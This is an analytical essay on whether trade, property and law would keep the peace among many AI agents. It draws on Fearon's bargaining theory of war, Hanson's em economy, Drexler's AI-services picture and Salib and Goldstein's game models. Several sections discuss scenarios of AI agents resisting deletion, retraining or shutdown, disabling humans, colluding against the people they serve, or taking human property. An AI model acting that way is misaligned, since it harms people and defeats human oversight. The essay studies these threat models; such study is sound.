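# Would trade, property rights and law keep the peace among many AI agents?

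## The claim and the theory of war behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can trade, make agreements or attack. If large numbers of agents come to do most of the world's work, some of them will want the same hardware, energy or money, and one way to get them is by force. This could include seizing another agent's machines, locking it out of its accounts or shutting it down for good. Several writers nevertheless expect a world of many AI agents to be mostly peaceful. The economist Robin Hanson argues something like this for a society of emulations, which are working software copies of particular human brains. Other versions of the argument start from the engineer Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as many specialised services.

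The claim has three parts. Trade discourages fighting, because an agent that attacks a customer or a supplier loses the business. Property rights, meaning recognised claims to control a resource and exclude others from it, give each agent something to lose if the rules break down. A legal order consists of shared rules, a recognised way of judging breaches and actors who enforce the judgments. It settles disputes with less loss than a fight would and punishes whoever starts one. These three do not always occur together. Smugglers trade with no court to turn to, and neighbours who never buy from each other can still live under the same law.

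The claim that trade and open markets make war less likely is centuries old and is called the commercial peace. Montesquieu (1748) wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* that two nations that trade become dependent on each other and so tend toward peace. Kant (1795), in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, called the spirit of commerce incompatible with war.

Kant also had an argument about law. He thought a constitution could work "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent", so long as its rules set their selfish inclinations against one another. This idea is attractive if we cannot vouch for the values of AI agents, but it assumes that the devils live in a state whose laws compel them. For relations between states, which have no such laws above them, Kant relied on commerce and the power of money. How well his argument about law applies to AI agents therefore depends largely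 on whether they would be subject to enforced laws.

### Why rational parties would ever fight

Whether trade, property and law prevent war depends on what causes it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that the usual explanations don't address the main difficulty, which is why the two sides fail to reach a settlement that would leave both better off. Such a settlement exists because war is destructive, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war ends in.

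Two parties, A and B, dispute 100 units of something divisible, such as computing time. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would use up 10 units by fighting, win or lose. On average, then, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A should accept any deal that gives it more than 50. B should accept any deal that leaves it more than 30, so A can get anything below 70. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both.

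Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If A wins with probability p, and the two sides' costs of war are cA and cB as fractions of the stake, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB, so its width is the sum of the costs. Unequal strength does not narrow it. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range moves to 80–100, which is still 20 units wide, so a deal is still possible, though a worse one for the weaker side.

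The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, that there is one true probability of victory, and that the parties can divide the stake. Fearon thinks these assumptions are mild. Parties can usually make an indivisible prize divisible with side payments or a lottery, and Mafia families have apparently allotted construction contracts by lot to avoid wars among themselves. He also leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who gain from a war while others suffer the losses, though he considers both important in practice. An AI agent that attacks while its owner bears the losses would belong to the last group, which weakens the argument from trade.

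Now suppose A and B trade, each gaining 15, and war would end the trade. The forgone gain is an opportunity cost of war, and it raises each side's total cost from 10 to 25. War is then worth only 35 to A and 15 to B, and the bargaining range widens to 35–85. But A and B already had 20 units of room before they traded. If they could go to war even then, something other than a lack of room stopped them from agreeing, and it is unclear why 50 units should be enough.

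### Private information

One standard answer to Fearon's puzzle is that each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and has a reason to lie about them because looking tough gets it a better deal. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at even, provided it attacked at once. Japan's leaders knew their army was better than the Russians believed, but they could not convince the Russians by saying so. The Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

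Beliefs like these can eliminate the bargaining range. If A thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning and B thinks it has a 0.65 chance, A will accept no less than 50 and B no less than 55, which together come to more than the 100 units available. With trade, their minimums fall to 35 and 40, and a deal is possible again.

So trade appears to help. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, objected that if B gains 10 from trade, A can see that B has become more reluctant to fight and will demand 10 more, so the risk of war stays the same. Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, found a mistake in the proof. A also has trade to lose, so it becomes warier of making a demand that B might refuse, and the chance of war falls.

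To apply their method to A and B, suppose B's cost of fighting is, as far as A knows, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Without trade, A can safely demand 60. Each further unit adds five percentage points to the risk of war, and A does best by demanding 65 and accepting a 25 percent risk. If trade is worth 2 to each side, A still demands 65 but the risk drops to 15 percent, and if trade is worth 5 to each, the risk is zero. If trade is worth 15 to each, the risk remains zero but A's demand rises to 75, because even a B with no cost of fighting would rather give way than lose its trade. B is left with 25 of the disputed units instead of 35.

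Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, worried about that last step. A party considering a dispute can see in advance what trade is at stake. This makes it less willing to fight, but it also expects the other side to concede, which makes starting the dispute more tempting. Morrow concluded that the net effect could go either way. This is consistent with Polachek and Xiang, because their calculation begins once a demand is already coming, while Morrow also counted disputes that would otherwise never have begun. The danger is greatest where the bolder party has misjudged the other. Suppose A demands 80, thinking B has 15 units of trade to lose, but B has found another partner without A knowing and would lose nothing. B fights, because its real limit is 70.

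Gartzke and his co-authors thought trade also helped by giving parties ties they could cut instead of going to war. A party that threatens a valuable tie stands to lose something itself, so its threat is more believable than words alone. In the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States sold pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to its reserves at the International Monetary Fund, and Britain ordered a ceasefire.

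### Commitment problems

The other standard answer is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when neither side has secrets. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who both prefer peace to an open gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is betrayed first dies and can't retaliate.

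Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does, so B wins with probability 0.55 by striking first. A will hold back only if peace gives it at least 65, and B only if peace gives it at least 45. No division of 100 satisfies both. The 15 units of trade lower these requirements to 50 and 30, which makes peace possible. Trade would not be enough if striking first rather than second raised a side's chances by more than 50 percentage points, because the gain from striking first would then exceed the combined costs of war, including the lost trade.

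Changes in strength over time cause the same trouble more slowly. Suppose A and B divide 100 units a year for three years, and trade is worth 15 units a year to each. A war in any year takes 10 units from each side, settles the division for good and ends the trade. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year, but B is growing fast, so A's chance will be 0.1 from next year on.

War now is worth 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 170 to A. In peace, A can get at most all 100 disputed units this year, plus 15 from trade. After that A is too weak to bargain. Fighting next year would bring it only 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10, while two more years of trade bring it 30, so B can keep every disputed unit and A still won't fight. Peace is therefore worth at most 145 to A, and A attacks now. A split of 60 to 40 every year would have left both far better off than war, and B would gladly promise it today, but B would have no reason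 to keep that promise next year.

Without any trade, peace would have been worth 110 to A. Trade has narrowed the gap between war and peace from 60 units to 25, and if it were worth 24 a year instead of 15 it would have closed it. Fearon's general condition has the same character. In a game with endless rounds, the declining side attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining side's cost of war as a fraction of one round's stake, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a party gives to the next round relative to this one. Higher costs shrink the danger without abolishing it. For patient parties they shrink it surprisingly little: at δ = 0.9 the condition multiplies the cost by 0.01. Losing trade for good weighs ten times as much as losing the same amount once, but even that can be small beside a large shift in power.

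People behave only roughly as this theory predicts. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had students in Nanjing play a two-stage version in which the rising player could never offer enough in the first stage to satisfy the declining one. In theory every pair should have fought at once, but only 56.6 percent did. When the computer held the rising player to its promises, which should have ended the fighting, 44.3 percent still fought. Raising the cost of a fight from 5 tokens to 9 almost eliminated early wars, provided the rising player offered as much as it could at the start. These results are decent support for the idea that costs matter, but they also suggest that binding promises may not be enough to prevent a war.

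Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced first strikes, wars against rising powers and wars over strategic assets to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. A side that cedes a strategic asset, such as the Golan Heights, bargains from a weaker position afterwards. Computing hardware could well be such an asset for AI agents, since an agent with more of it can run more copies of itself or plan further ahead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists the allocation of computing power as something AIs might bargain over.

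Powell also doubted that private information explains as much as scholars had assumed. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew each other's strength well enough. Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. If AI agents turn out to be better than people at measuring and predicting one another, that would shorten some disputes, but it would not help when one party correctly predicts that the other will break its word.

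Trade and property discourage war mainly by giving each side more to lose. Law can also make promises believable, so the claim depends most on law where power is shifting fast. AI agents might have substitutes for law that humans lack. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions interpretability tools, which examine a system's inner workings and could let one AI verify another's commitments. Hammond and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, arguing that even AI systems that overcome human cooperation problems may create more complex ones of their own.

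### Peace for whom, and on what terms

Even if the claim is right and AI agents do not fight one another, humans would not necessarily be safe. The bargaining range depends on what each side could get by force, and a side that would almost certainly lose has little to bargain with. If B had a 5 percent chance of winning instead of 40, with no trade and the same cost of 10, war would be worth less than nothing to it, and it would accept a deal that left it none of the 100 units. AI agents could keep the peace among themselves while taking what humans own, either by force or through terms that humans are too weak to refuse.

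Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining theory to conflict between AI and humanity and argues that both of the theory's causes of war are especially likely there. AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and AIs and humans may analyse the same information differently. Whether AI agents would fight each other is therefore a separate question from whether they would fight people, and a reassuring answer to the first may not apply to the second.

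Nor does peace make an economy efficient or fair. Two agents can avoid war for decades by spending half their income on defences. Powell points out that many models of war leave out this spending, and that when it is included, a state may prefer to fight if removing a threat costs less than deterring it forever. As for fairness, in the example with private information, trade removed the risk of war and gave A ten more of the disputed units. Montesquieu did not expect commerce to do much for relations between individuals. He wrote that in countries moved only by the commercial spirit, people "traffic in every human action and all the moral virtues", and expect money for even the smallest things that humanity requires.

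## The case made for emulation and AI-service economies

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that engineers would learn to emulate a human brain before they learned to write an equally intelligent program from scratch. An emulation, which he later called an em, could do most jobs, and making another one would take little more than spare hardware. An em who practises contract law, for example, might welcome a new copy of herself whenever the copy could earn a living. Lenders would pay for the hardware, the copy would repay them out of her wages, and the copying would continue until contract lawyers earned the least that any such em would accept. Billions of copies of the first few dozen ems might fill almost every job. Humans could lose their wages and still get richer, provided they owned shares in the firms that lent to ems.

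Ems would then have a motive for revolt, since they would do nearly all the work and owe a good part of their earnings to humans. Hanson asked what would happen if they refused to repay the loans and seized everything else as well. He answered by asking why short people don't get together and kill all the tall people. One reason he gave is that blond people might be next, and "who knows where it would all end". Another is that some of short people's best friends are tall. He granted that many groups in any society could seize power if their members could coordinate, but pointed out that they rarely do.

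Fear of being next deters people from killing a group because everyone belongs to many groups. People who killed everyone short might themselves be blond or left-handed, so the precedent would endanger them. It is less clear that ems who robbed humans would endanger themselves. No em is a human, and because ems run on computers while humans live in bodies, ems might be able to rob humans without going on to rob one another.

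On friendship, Hanson thought violence was more common between groups separated by geography or culture, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. He therefore advised letting ems live and work among humans, with the two groups dealing with each other through the same institutions that ems use among themselves. He thought it might be unwise to banish ems to space or treat them as property, and added in a note that a similar argument applies to AIs capable of wanting to revolt. Companies today own their AI agents outright, so his warning would apply if those agents became capable of wanting to revolt.

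If separation breeds violence, the world that Hanson (2016) described in *The Age of Em* may not be very peaceful. Humans live far from the few dense cities where ems work, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, so an hour's conversation with a human would take up about six weeks of the em's life. Ems that run at different speeds also have different cultures. Ems and humans would be further apart than any two human nations, and the ems themselves might divide into something like separate peoples.

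### Retiring among capable strangers

In 2009 Hanson applied the argument to robots and AIs of every kind, this time basing it on law. When he asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like, most wanted weak, short-lived ones without values of their own. He thought this was a mistake, and asked his readers to imagine having to move abroad. They would look for a country with useful work, cheap goods and little risk of robbery or murder, he argued. They wouldn't look for one whose people were stupid and sickly, or choose it by how its people answer surveys about their values.

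Hanson thought that while robots are not vastly more capable than humans, humans should want them to be able and law-abiding, as they want immigrants to be. Once robots are vastly more capable, he compared the human position to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell and mainly need the locals to respect their savings. If robots use the same law with humans that they use to keep the peace among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their investments in a world they no longer run. He thought the robots' values would then matter little, unless the newcomers were numerous enough to vote the law away or unhappy enough to rebel.

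Although the analogy doesn't spell this out, a pensioner abroad is safe because courts that let the locals take her savings would make the locals' own savings less safe, and most of them expect to be old one day. Hanson expects em minds to lose flexibility with age and retire to much slower speeds, at which point they would be as easy to rob as humans. He suggests that the institutions the strong use to keep peace among themselves may also protect retired ems and humans. An em who will be slow and weak later has a selfish reason to want that protection, but an AI agent that never ages, or whose owner simply replaces it, has no such reason.

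The analogy also depends heavily on everyone living under "the same law". Courts in slave-owning societies enforced contracts and protected property among free people, but treated slaves as part of that property. A law can keep the peace among the strong while excluding a weaker class altogether, and the exclusion may make it more stable if the strong share the proceeds. Hanson would presumably reply that the best time to prevent this is early, while humans still have skills and votes, by getting robots used to a law that covers everyone. That policy is reasonable, but it relies on a hope about how institutions develop, and the analogy gives no reason why robots would keep such a law once they could change it.

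### What Hanson expects of war

Hanson saw no clear military consequences of emulation beyond the risks of rapid change. Soldiers with recent backups need not fear death, and when one was killed, commanders would lose hardware but no skill or experience. He regarded this as cheap labour applied to armies, and said it did not determine whether attack is cheaper than defence or how fast armies can grow compared with economies.

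Cheap soldiers matter more than that in Fearon's theory, because a cheaper war leaves less room for a deal. If emulation cuts each side's cost of war in the earlier example from 10 units to 2, the bargaining range shrinks from 20 units to 4. That is still enough if the two sides agree about their chances. But if A puts its chance of winning at 60% and B puts its own at 45%, A will insist on at least 58 units and B on at least 43, which together exceed the 100 available. The deal then fails over a disagreement of only five percentage points, which would not have stopped them from settling easily at the old cost.

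The dangers Hanson names lie mostly in the transition. He thought ems were more likely to cause military trouble if they arrived suddenly than if they arrived gradually. He preferred to speed up the research, because computers would keep getting cheaper during a delay, so the first ems would spread faster and their arrival would be more sudden. He also warns that a collapse or a big revolution during the em era could kill both humans and retired ems. He does not treat trade as a cure for war in earlier periods either. In his account, settled farming made both trade and war possible, and deaths from war then fell slowly over about ten thousand years.

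His growth figures suggest why the transition could be dangerous. He expects the em economy to double about once a month, whereas the industrial economy has taken roughly fifteen years. If one of two equal regions adopts ems six months before the other, it will be 64 times as large by the time the second begins. If the chance of winning a war were proportional to economic size, the early region's chance would rise from 50 to about 98 percent. Under Fearon's condition for a preventive attack, with six-month rounds and δ = 0.95, the late region attacks at once unless it expects war to cost about 174 times one round's stake. Trade could hardly raise the cost that far, since everything in dispute, now and in the future, is worth only 20 rounds' stakes to the late region. This danger depends on unequal growth, though. If every region doubled each month together, their relative strength would not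 change.

Once the em economy has settled down, Hanson's main safeguard is the clan, meaning all the copies of one original human. Punishing a copy that expects to be deleted that night is pointless, so Hanson expects the law to hold clans liable for their members, and clans to police their members to protect a shared reputation. In 1994 he suggested that copy families could pay one another's fines and insure against the cost. This seems a good answer to crime by individual copies, but it is less useful when the clan itself is the aggressor.

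Emulation also looks unlikely to come before artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts human brain emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, unless AGI speeds it up, in which case it would perhaps come several years after AGI. An em would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At those prices, ems would not drive down wages. Hanson's argument from law does not depend on ems, but some of his other reasons do, because they rely on ems remembering human lives, with friends and a habit of obeying the law. AI agents would have at most whatever similar ties and habits their training gave them.

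### Drexler's services and the people who direct them

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that it is a mistake to picture advanced AI as a population of minds. He expected research and development to produce an ever wider range of services, including the service of developing new services, until together they could do everything people hoped a single general agent would do. His standard example was a language translation service, which takes in a text, returns another text and stops. It may need extensive knowledge of history or chemistry to translate well, but if its developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, it will use all its computation for translating.

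An agent with interests of its own still has goals after it finishes a job. Many writers expect capable agents to seek more hardware and protection from shutdown, because these would help with almost any long-term goal. They don't help with a goal that ends the same day, and Drexler argued that bounded goals like this are enough to provide services of any quality. He conceded that a system of services could drift towards acquiring resources even if no single service aimed to do so.

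If Drexler is right, an economy of services contains few AI parties that could go to war. A translation service owns nothing and gains nothing from a sale, so property and trade don't restrain it, but it doesn't need restraining. The companies, governments and individuals who direct the services are the ones with something to gain or lose. The question then becomes largely the old one of whether trade keeps the peace among humans, who would now have far better weapons and advisers.

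Drexler thought his work made the problem of what AI systems might choose to do look fairly tractable, and drew attention to what humans might choose to do with them. He acknowledged that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. He did not think competition would force leaders to hand strategic decisions to AI, because quality matters more than speed in strategy, unlike in tactics, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest one. He thought senior people would probably keep that authority. This would leave decisions about war with human leaders, including the self-interested ones whom Fearon set aside.

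Drexler also thought it fairly easy to stop AI systems from colluding against the people they serve. He proposed using diverse systems with different knowledge and roles, having some compete to propose solutions and others compete to find faults, and giving the critics no memory of past dealings so that they can't return favours. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from trade, since traders keep their promises partly because their partners will remember. Agents that remember one another and make contracts can build reputations but can also conspire, so an economy designed to rule out conspiracy would lose some of what makes trade peaceful.

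Drexler relied on defence to keep the peace. In *Reframing Superintelligence* he imagined AI systems competing to invent attacks and countermeasures in simulations that favour the attacker. Well-resourced security services would then deploy the countermeasures before dangerous agents appeared. They would watch physical activity closely enough to know the most that any untrustworthy actor could do, and would keep enough force ready to stop it. An AI system with enormous abilities could not dominate a world whose defenders had such abilities too. Crude versions might require tight limits on everyone's physical resources, though he hoped that well-designed ones could be milder.

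This is much closer to Kant's state with coercive laws than to his spirit of commerce. It also assumes that somebody can build the defences unopposed. Drexler noted that an AI agent's attempt to take over the world would provoke pre-emptive opposition from powerful actors. To outsiders, a programme of surveillance and superior force could look much like such an attempt. Drexler called for "genuinely defensive" services, and he recognised that many nominally defensive systems today can also attack, which drives arms races. He left open how the interests of powerful actors would align well enough to achieve this.

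After OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, Drexler revised parts of the report. He still thought that the services picture fitted the facts, and he knew of no persuasive argument for building powerful unitary agents. But language models had shown that one system could do many jobs, and they could readily play the part of an agent with dangerous aims. General agents therefore looked easier to build than he had thought, and he now considered their development likely. He still expected the main threat to come from people, through irresponsibility, malice or a desire for power. The revisions matter here because every agent that people build and leave running with its own goals weakens the claim that a service economy has few AIs that could be parties to a war.

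### The shared argument as premises

The argument below concludes that AI agents will mostly not fight one another. It is a reconstruction, because neither author sets out the whole argument as a list.

| Premise | Hanson | Drexler |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are many actors with separate interests. | States it, though he expects most ems to be copies of about a thousand people. | States that many comparable AI systems will exist side by side. The separate interests are mostly human ones. |
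| 2. No actor or lasting alliance can defeat all the others. | Grants that some groups could seize power if they coordinated, and argues that coordination on that scale is hard. | States it for any single AI system, but allows that one organisation could pull far ahead. |
| 3. The actors depend on one another through trade. | States it. | Mentions interdependence between institutions as something that policy might promote. The reader must supply the rest. |
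| 4. They share a law inherited from human society. | States it, and considers good law the thing most worth preserving. | Leaves the legal order open, including whether several systems of law would coexist. The reader must supply it. |
| 5. Attack therefore costs more than it gains. | Offers the fear of being next, but leaves open whether attack is cheaper than defence. The reader must supply most of it. | Treats it as a goal that defenders could reach by preparing first. |

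Hanson and Drexler both expect peace, but for largely different reasons. Hanson attributes it to the habits and institutions of a commercial society, while Drexler attributes it to having few AI systems with motives and more than enough defence. Together, they provide support for all five premises, but the two arguments describe different worlds. Drexler's services have no property to protect, whereas Hanson's ems have lives and interests of their own, making them the kind of agent Drexler thought unnecessary.

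The argument depends mainly on premise 5, which premises 1 to 4 do not establish. Even a state with many trading partners and treaties can be in the position of Fearon's declining side. To cover humans, the argument also needs the premise that AI agents cannot take human property without making their own less secure. Hanson comes close to stating this premise in his retirement analogy. Drexler did not need it, because he expected people to keep directing the systems.

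### Early replies

Katja Grace, who writes about the future of AI, agreed with Hanson that law would and should get more attention than values, but for a different reason. She argued that an AI that truly shared your values would be far better than one that merely traded with you, because it would be something like a whole economy devoted to pleasing you. But a mind cleverer than yours will do things you did not foresee, and you cannot easily tell whether it did them for your sake. It is easier to check whether it followed rules. People already rely on rules for companies, since it is hard to find out whether a firm gave its workers proper toilet breaks, and virtually impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks was the best possible one by some agreed set of values.

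This supports premise 4 but makes it conditional on premise 2. Grace had in mind AI that improves in steps, with no single agent stronger than all of human society for a long time. If the first powerful AI is strong enough to ignore everyone except its programmer, its values may matter most, because nobody is left to enforce rules. She also observed that organisations follow rules because of incentives rather than natural respect for them. AI agents that obey a law for that reason will do so only as long as somebody can detect and punish breaches.

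Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, attacked premises 1, 2 and 5 together. He argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related ems whose members willingly die for the group. Their first advantage is productivity. A superorganism can save an em when it is most rested and alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards, which Shulman thought might multiply output several times over. It could also test a new kind of training on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the others. Ems who objected to deletion could do none of this, and with wages near subsistence, even a modest advantage might let superorganisms outbid them for hardware.

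The same willingness to die can also weaken deterrence. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. That prospect would deter people who value their own lives, but a superorganism can regard the loss as no worse than the deletions it carries out every day. In the units of the earlier example, the first to strike is certain to win all 100, so each side will keep the peace only if peace gives it at least 100 minus its own cost of war. If war costs each side 10 units in damage and 15 in lost trade, each would demand 75 of the 100. With the same damage, an even split could prevent war only if trade were worth at least 40 to each side.

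Ten units of damage is probably too low, since retaliation that kills 90 percent of the inhabitants would presumably wreck most of their machines. Shulman assumed that the victor could rebuild quickly from the spoils, but a power that has just been completely destroyed may not have much left to take. Still, the direction of the effect is right, because the less an actor minds losing its members, the more deterrence depends on the threat of losing hardware and trade.

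Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain and mostly unnecessary. Species and firms have always managed strong loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. Copies that adapt to different jobs drift apart, and resetting them all to one saved version would erase what each had learned. Property, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains that Shulman wanted from self-sacrifice. An em could even agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. Ems would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft and enslavement by other people's copies, and applying those rights among copies of the same person would take little extra effort.

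Hanson accepted that em organisations might be somewhat larger than human ones, and denied only that they would grow to span a civilisation. That is a fair answer to the prediction of a single ruling superorganism, but the first-strike example requires only two large ones. Hanson's own description of ems supports much of that example, since he expects most of them to belong to about a thousand clans and to fear the death of a particular copy much less than people do.

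Shulman also thought superorganisms could keep the peace through joint inspections. Two rival governments could staff inspection teams with copies from both sides, let them search everywhere, and regularly reset them to a saved state so that no inspector could carry military secrets home. This would do much to solve both of Fearon's problems, because each side could verify the other's strength and catch broken promises early. If more governments joined, the arrangement could grow into a single worldwide authority, though the resulting peace would no longer be among many independent actors. Shulman thought ems would probably want such an authority, to escape a competition that would otherwise push each group into increasingly risky changes to its own minds.

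In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether premise 4 could hold for processing time on computers, the property that matters most to ems. They concluded that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is ultimately easy to steal. They tentatively thought that computers can be made secure, so they recommended open research and open-source software, but warned that openness could be more dangerous if computers are fundamentally insecure. Like Hanson, they thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual.

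Their condition also bears on premise 5. An army that conquers a factory town usually damages it, but a thief who takes over a data centre through its software may get it intact, which removes much of Fearon's reason to settle. A computer stolen from an em may also hold a copy of that em. Hanson worried that pirates could turn one stolen copy into millions of slaves, and he expected ems to be "somewhat paranoid about security", perhaps keeping their brains in skulls that self-destruct if anyone breaks in. Drexler was more optimistic and pointed out that some practical operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security. Such proofs protect a machine only if its owner runs the proven software, and they don't stop an insider from handing over the password.

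## Formal models of trading, arming and attacking

An attack is worthwhile only if the attacker gains more than it gives up. Hanson and Drexler did not put numbers on these gains and losses, but Salib and Goldstein (2026) did in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, using a game with two players, humans and AIs. They consider AIs that are roughly as capable as people, want somewhat different things, and could do great damage in a fight but would not be sure to win. They propose that the law let such AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them.

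The model starts from current law, under which a company owns its AI systems and may delete or retrain them as it likes. A company earns more from an AI that shares its goals, so it will replace one that doesn't. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist. Since police and courts would take the owner's side, it also has a reason to disable humans in general. Each player can either attack the other or ignore it.

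| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each player gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other player holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

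Salib and Goldstein considered forbidding humans to delete or retrain AIs while letting owners decide what the AIs work on. In their example, an AI that submits to this gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500, which both prefer to fighting. But the AI needs more than 1,000 to submit, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this to leaving the AI alone. If the total were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. Humans would also always be tempted to withdraw the protection, because whatever the AI gets reduces their own share.

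Trade is different because it creates something new to share. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Without courts, this deal is also a prisoner's dilemma, because a party that takes what it was promised and gives nothing back gets 5, while one that keeps its promise gets 3. If a court makes cheats pay damages, cheating yields only 2, so both sides keep their promises.

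An attack can win the prize of 5,000 only once, while trade earns each side 3 every round and can be repeated. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade. Salib and Goldstein conclude that humans and AIs with enforceable contracts would both do best to keep trading.

### Patience, trust and the size of the prize

This sum gives a gain in the last round the same weight as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting later rounds would generally just mean more rounds are needed. With their numbers, that holds only for very patient players. If δ is again the weight given to the next round, endless trade is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.9995, trade overtakes attack after about 3,600 rounds. At δ = 0.999 it never does, because endless trade is worth only 3,000.

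The patience required depends on how long a round lasts. If a round is a day, a δ of 0.9994 means valuing a gain a year away at about 80 percent of the same gain today, and most firms are more patient than that. Hardly anyone is patient enough if a round is a year. The useful comparison is between a year's trade and the prize. A player that discounts the future by 5 percent a year will prefer trade if each year's trade brings in more than 5 percent of the prize, which is 250 here.

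The chance that an AI agent won't be around later also limits how much trade is worth to it. If a newer model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of replacing it each round, trade is worth at most 3,000 to the agent, however patient it is. Salib thinks the law would have to include something like a right not to be switched off, which would lower this risk but would not stop a better model from taking the agent's customers.

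To keep the peace, trade must also have no foreseeable end. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview with Filan, Salib agreed that if both sides can foresee the date of a war, each will want to strike before that date, then before the other's early strike, and so on back to the present. He said people should be "medium worried" about this.

The article's appendix describes a three-round game in which trade still wins, but only because an attacker loses its earlier gains from trade. Each round of trade brings 4, so three rounds bring 12. A player that attacks one that doesn't attack gets 10 in total, whenever it attacks, so attacking in the third round means giving up the 8 already earned from trade. If the attacker could keep the 8 and add the 10, it would have 18 and would certainly attack. The other player would foresee this and attack in the second round, and so on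 back to the start. Some gains from trade clearly are kept. For example, a person who has received a vaccine stays vaccinated after the war begins.

The main model has the same feature, and it also keeps the prize fixed at 5,000 however rich trade makes the world. If δ is 0.9998, future trade is always worth 15,000. If an attacker could seize everything its victim had earned so far, the prize would grow by 3 every round, and attacking would become the better choice after about 3,300 rounds. Peace would then last only if the gains from trade grew along with the wealth worth stealing, or if war destroyed most of that wealth. Salib and Goldstein do let the prize grow with the economy in a later example, where war destroys a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. But peace there depends on the two sides striking a bargain, as in Fearon's theory.

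Salib and Goldstein point out that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more than attack. A player that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. The game has become a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each will settle for a hare if they doubt the others will help.

The more trade is worth, the more risk of being attacked a player can accept and still do better by trading. If trade is worth 5,001, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attacked makes attacking the better choice. If trade is worth 6,000, a player can accept a chance of up to 50 percent, and at 15,000 about 91 percent. So 1,667 rounds are enough to make trade better than attack, but it takes 2,000 to make trade the safer choice too. Law could help by making each side's behaviour more predictable to the other. Salib and Goldstein would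 grant AIs these rights early, before any AI is dangerous, because humans would then be giving up what they could simply take, which would show that they meant it.

All this treats humans and AIs as two blocs. In another footnote, Salib and Goldstein defend the simplification by arguing that copies of the first AGI might share goals and act as one, and that its arrival might discourage investment in other AGIs. The second point seems doubtful, since their introduction cites rival models from Anthropic and OpenAI as signs of how fast AI is progressing.

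When there are many actors, attacking one doesn't necessarily end trade with the rest. Suppose ten actors trade with one another, each gaining 3 a round in total, and any of them could destroy one partner and take a ninth of the earlier prize, about 556. If the others keep trading with the attacker, it loses only a third of a unit per round, and restraint would still take 1,667 rounds to become worthwhile. If the attacker can replace its victim with a new partner, it loses nothing. But if all the others refuse to trade with it, it loses 3 a round, and restraint becomes worthwhile after 186 rounds. A group of traders can therefore be safer or more dangerous than a pair, depending on how the others respond to an attack.

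### Many armed producers

Salib and Goldstein's players spend nothing on weapons while they trade. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) surveys models in which players do spend on weapons. In these models nobody enforces property rights, and each actor divides its resources between producing goods and arming itself to seize or defend them. The economist Trygve Haavelmo built the first such model in 1954. Other economists ignored it, but Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman led a revival of the approach some decades later.

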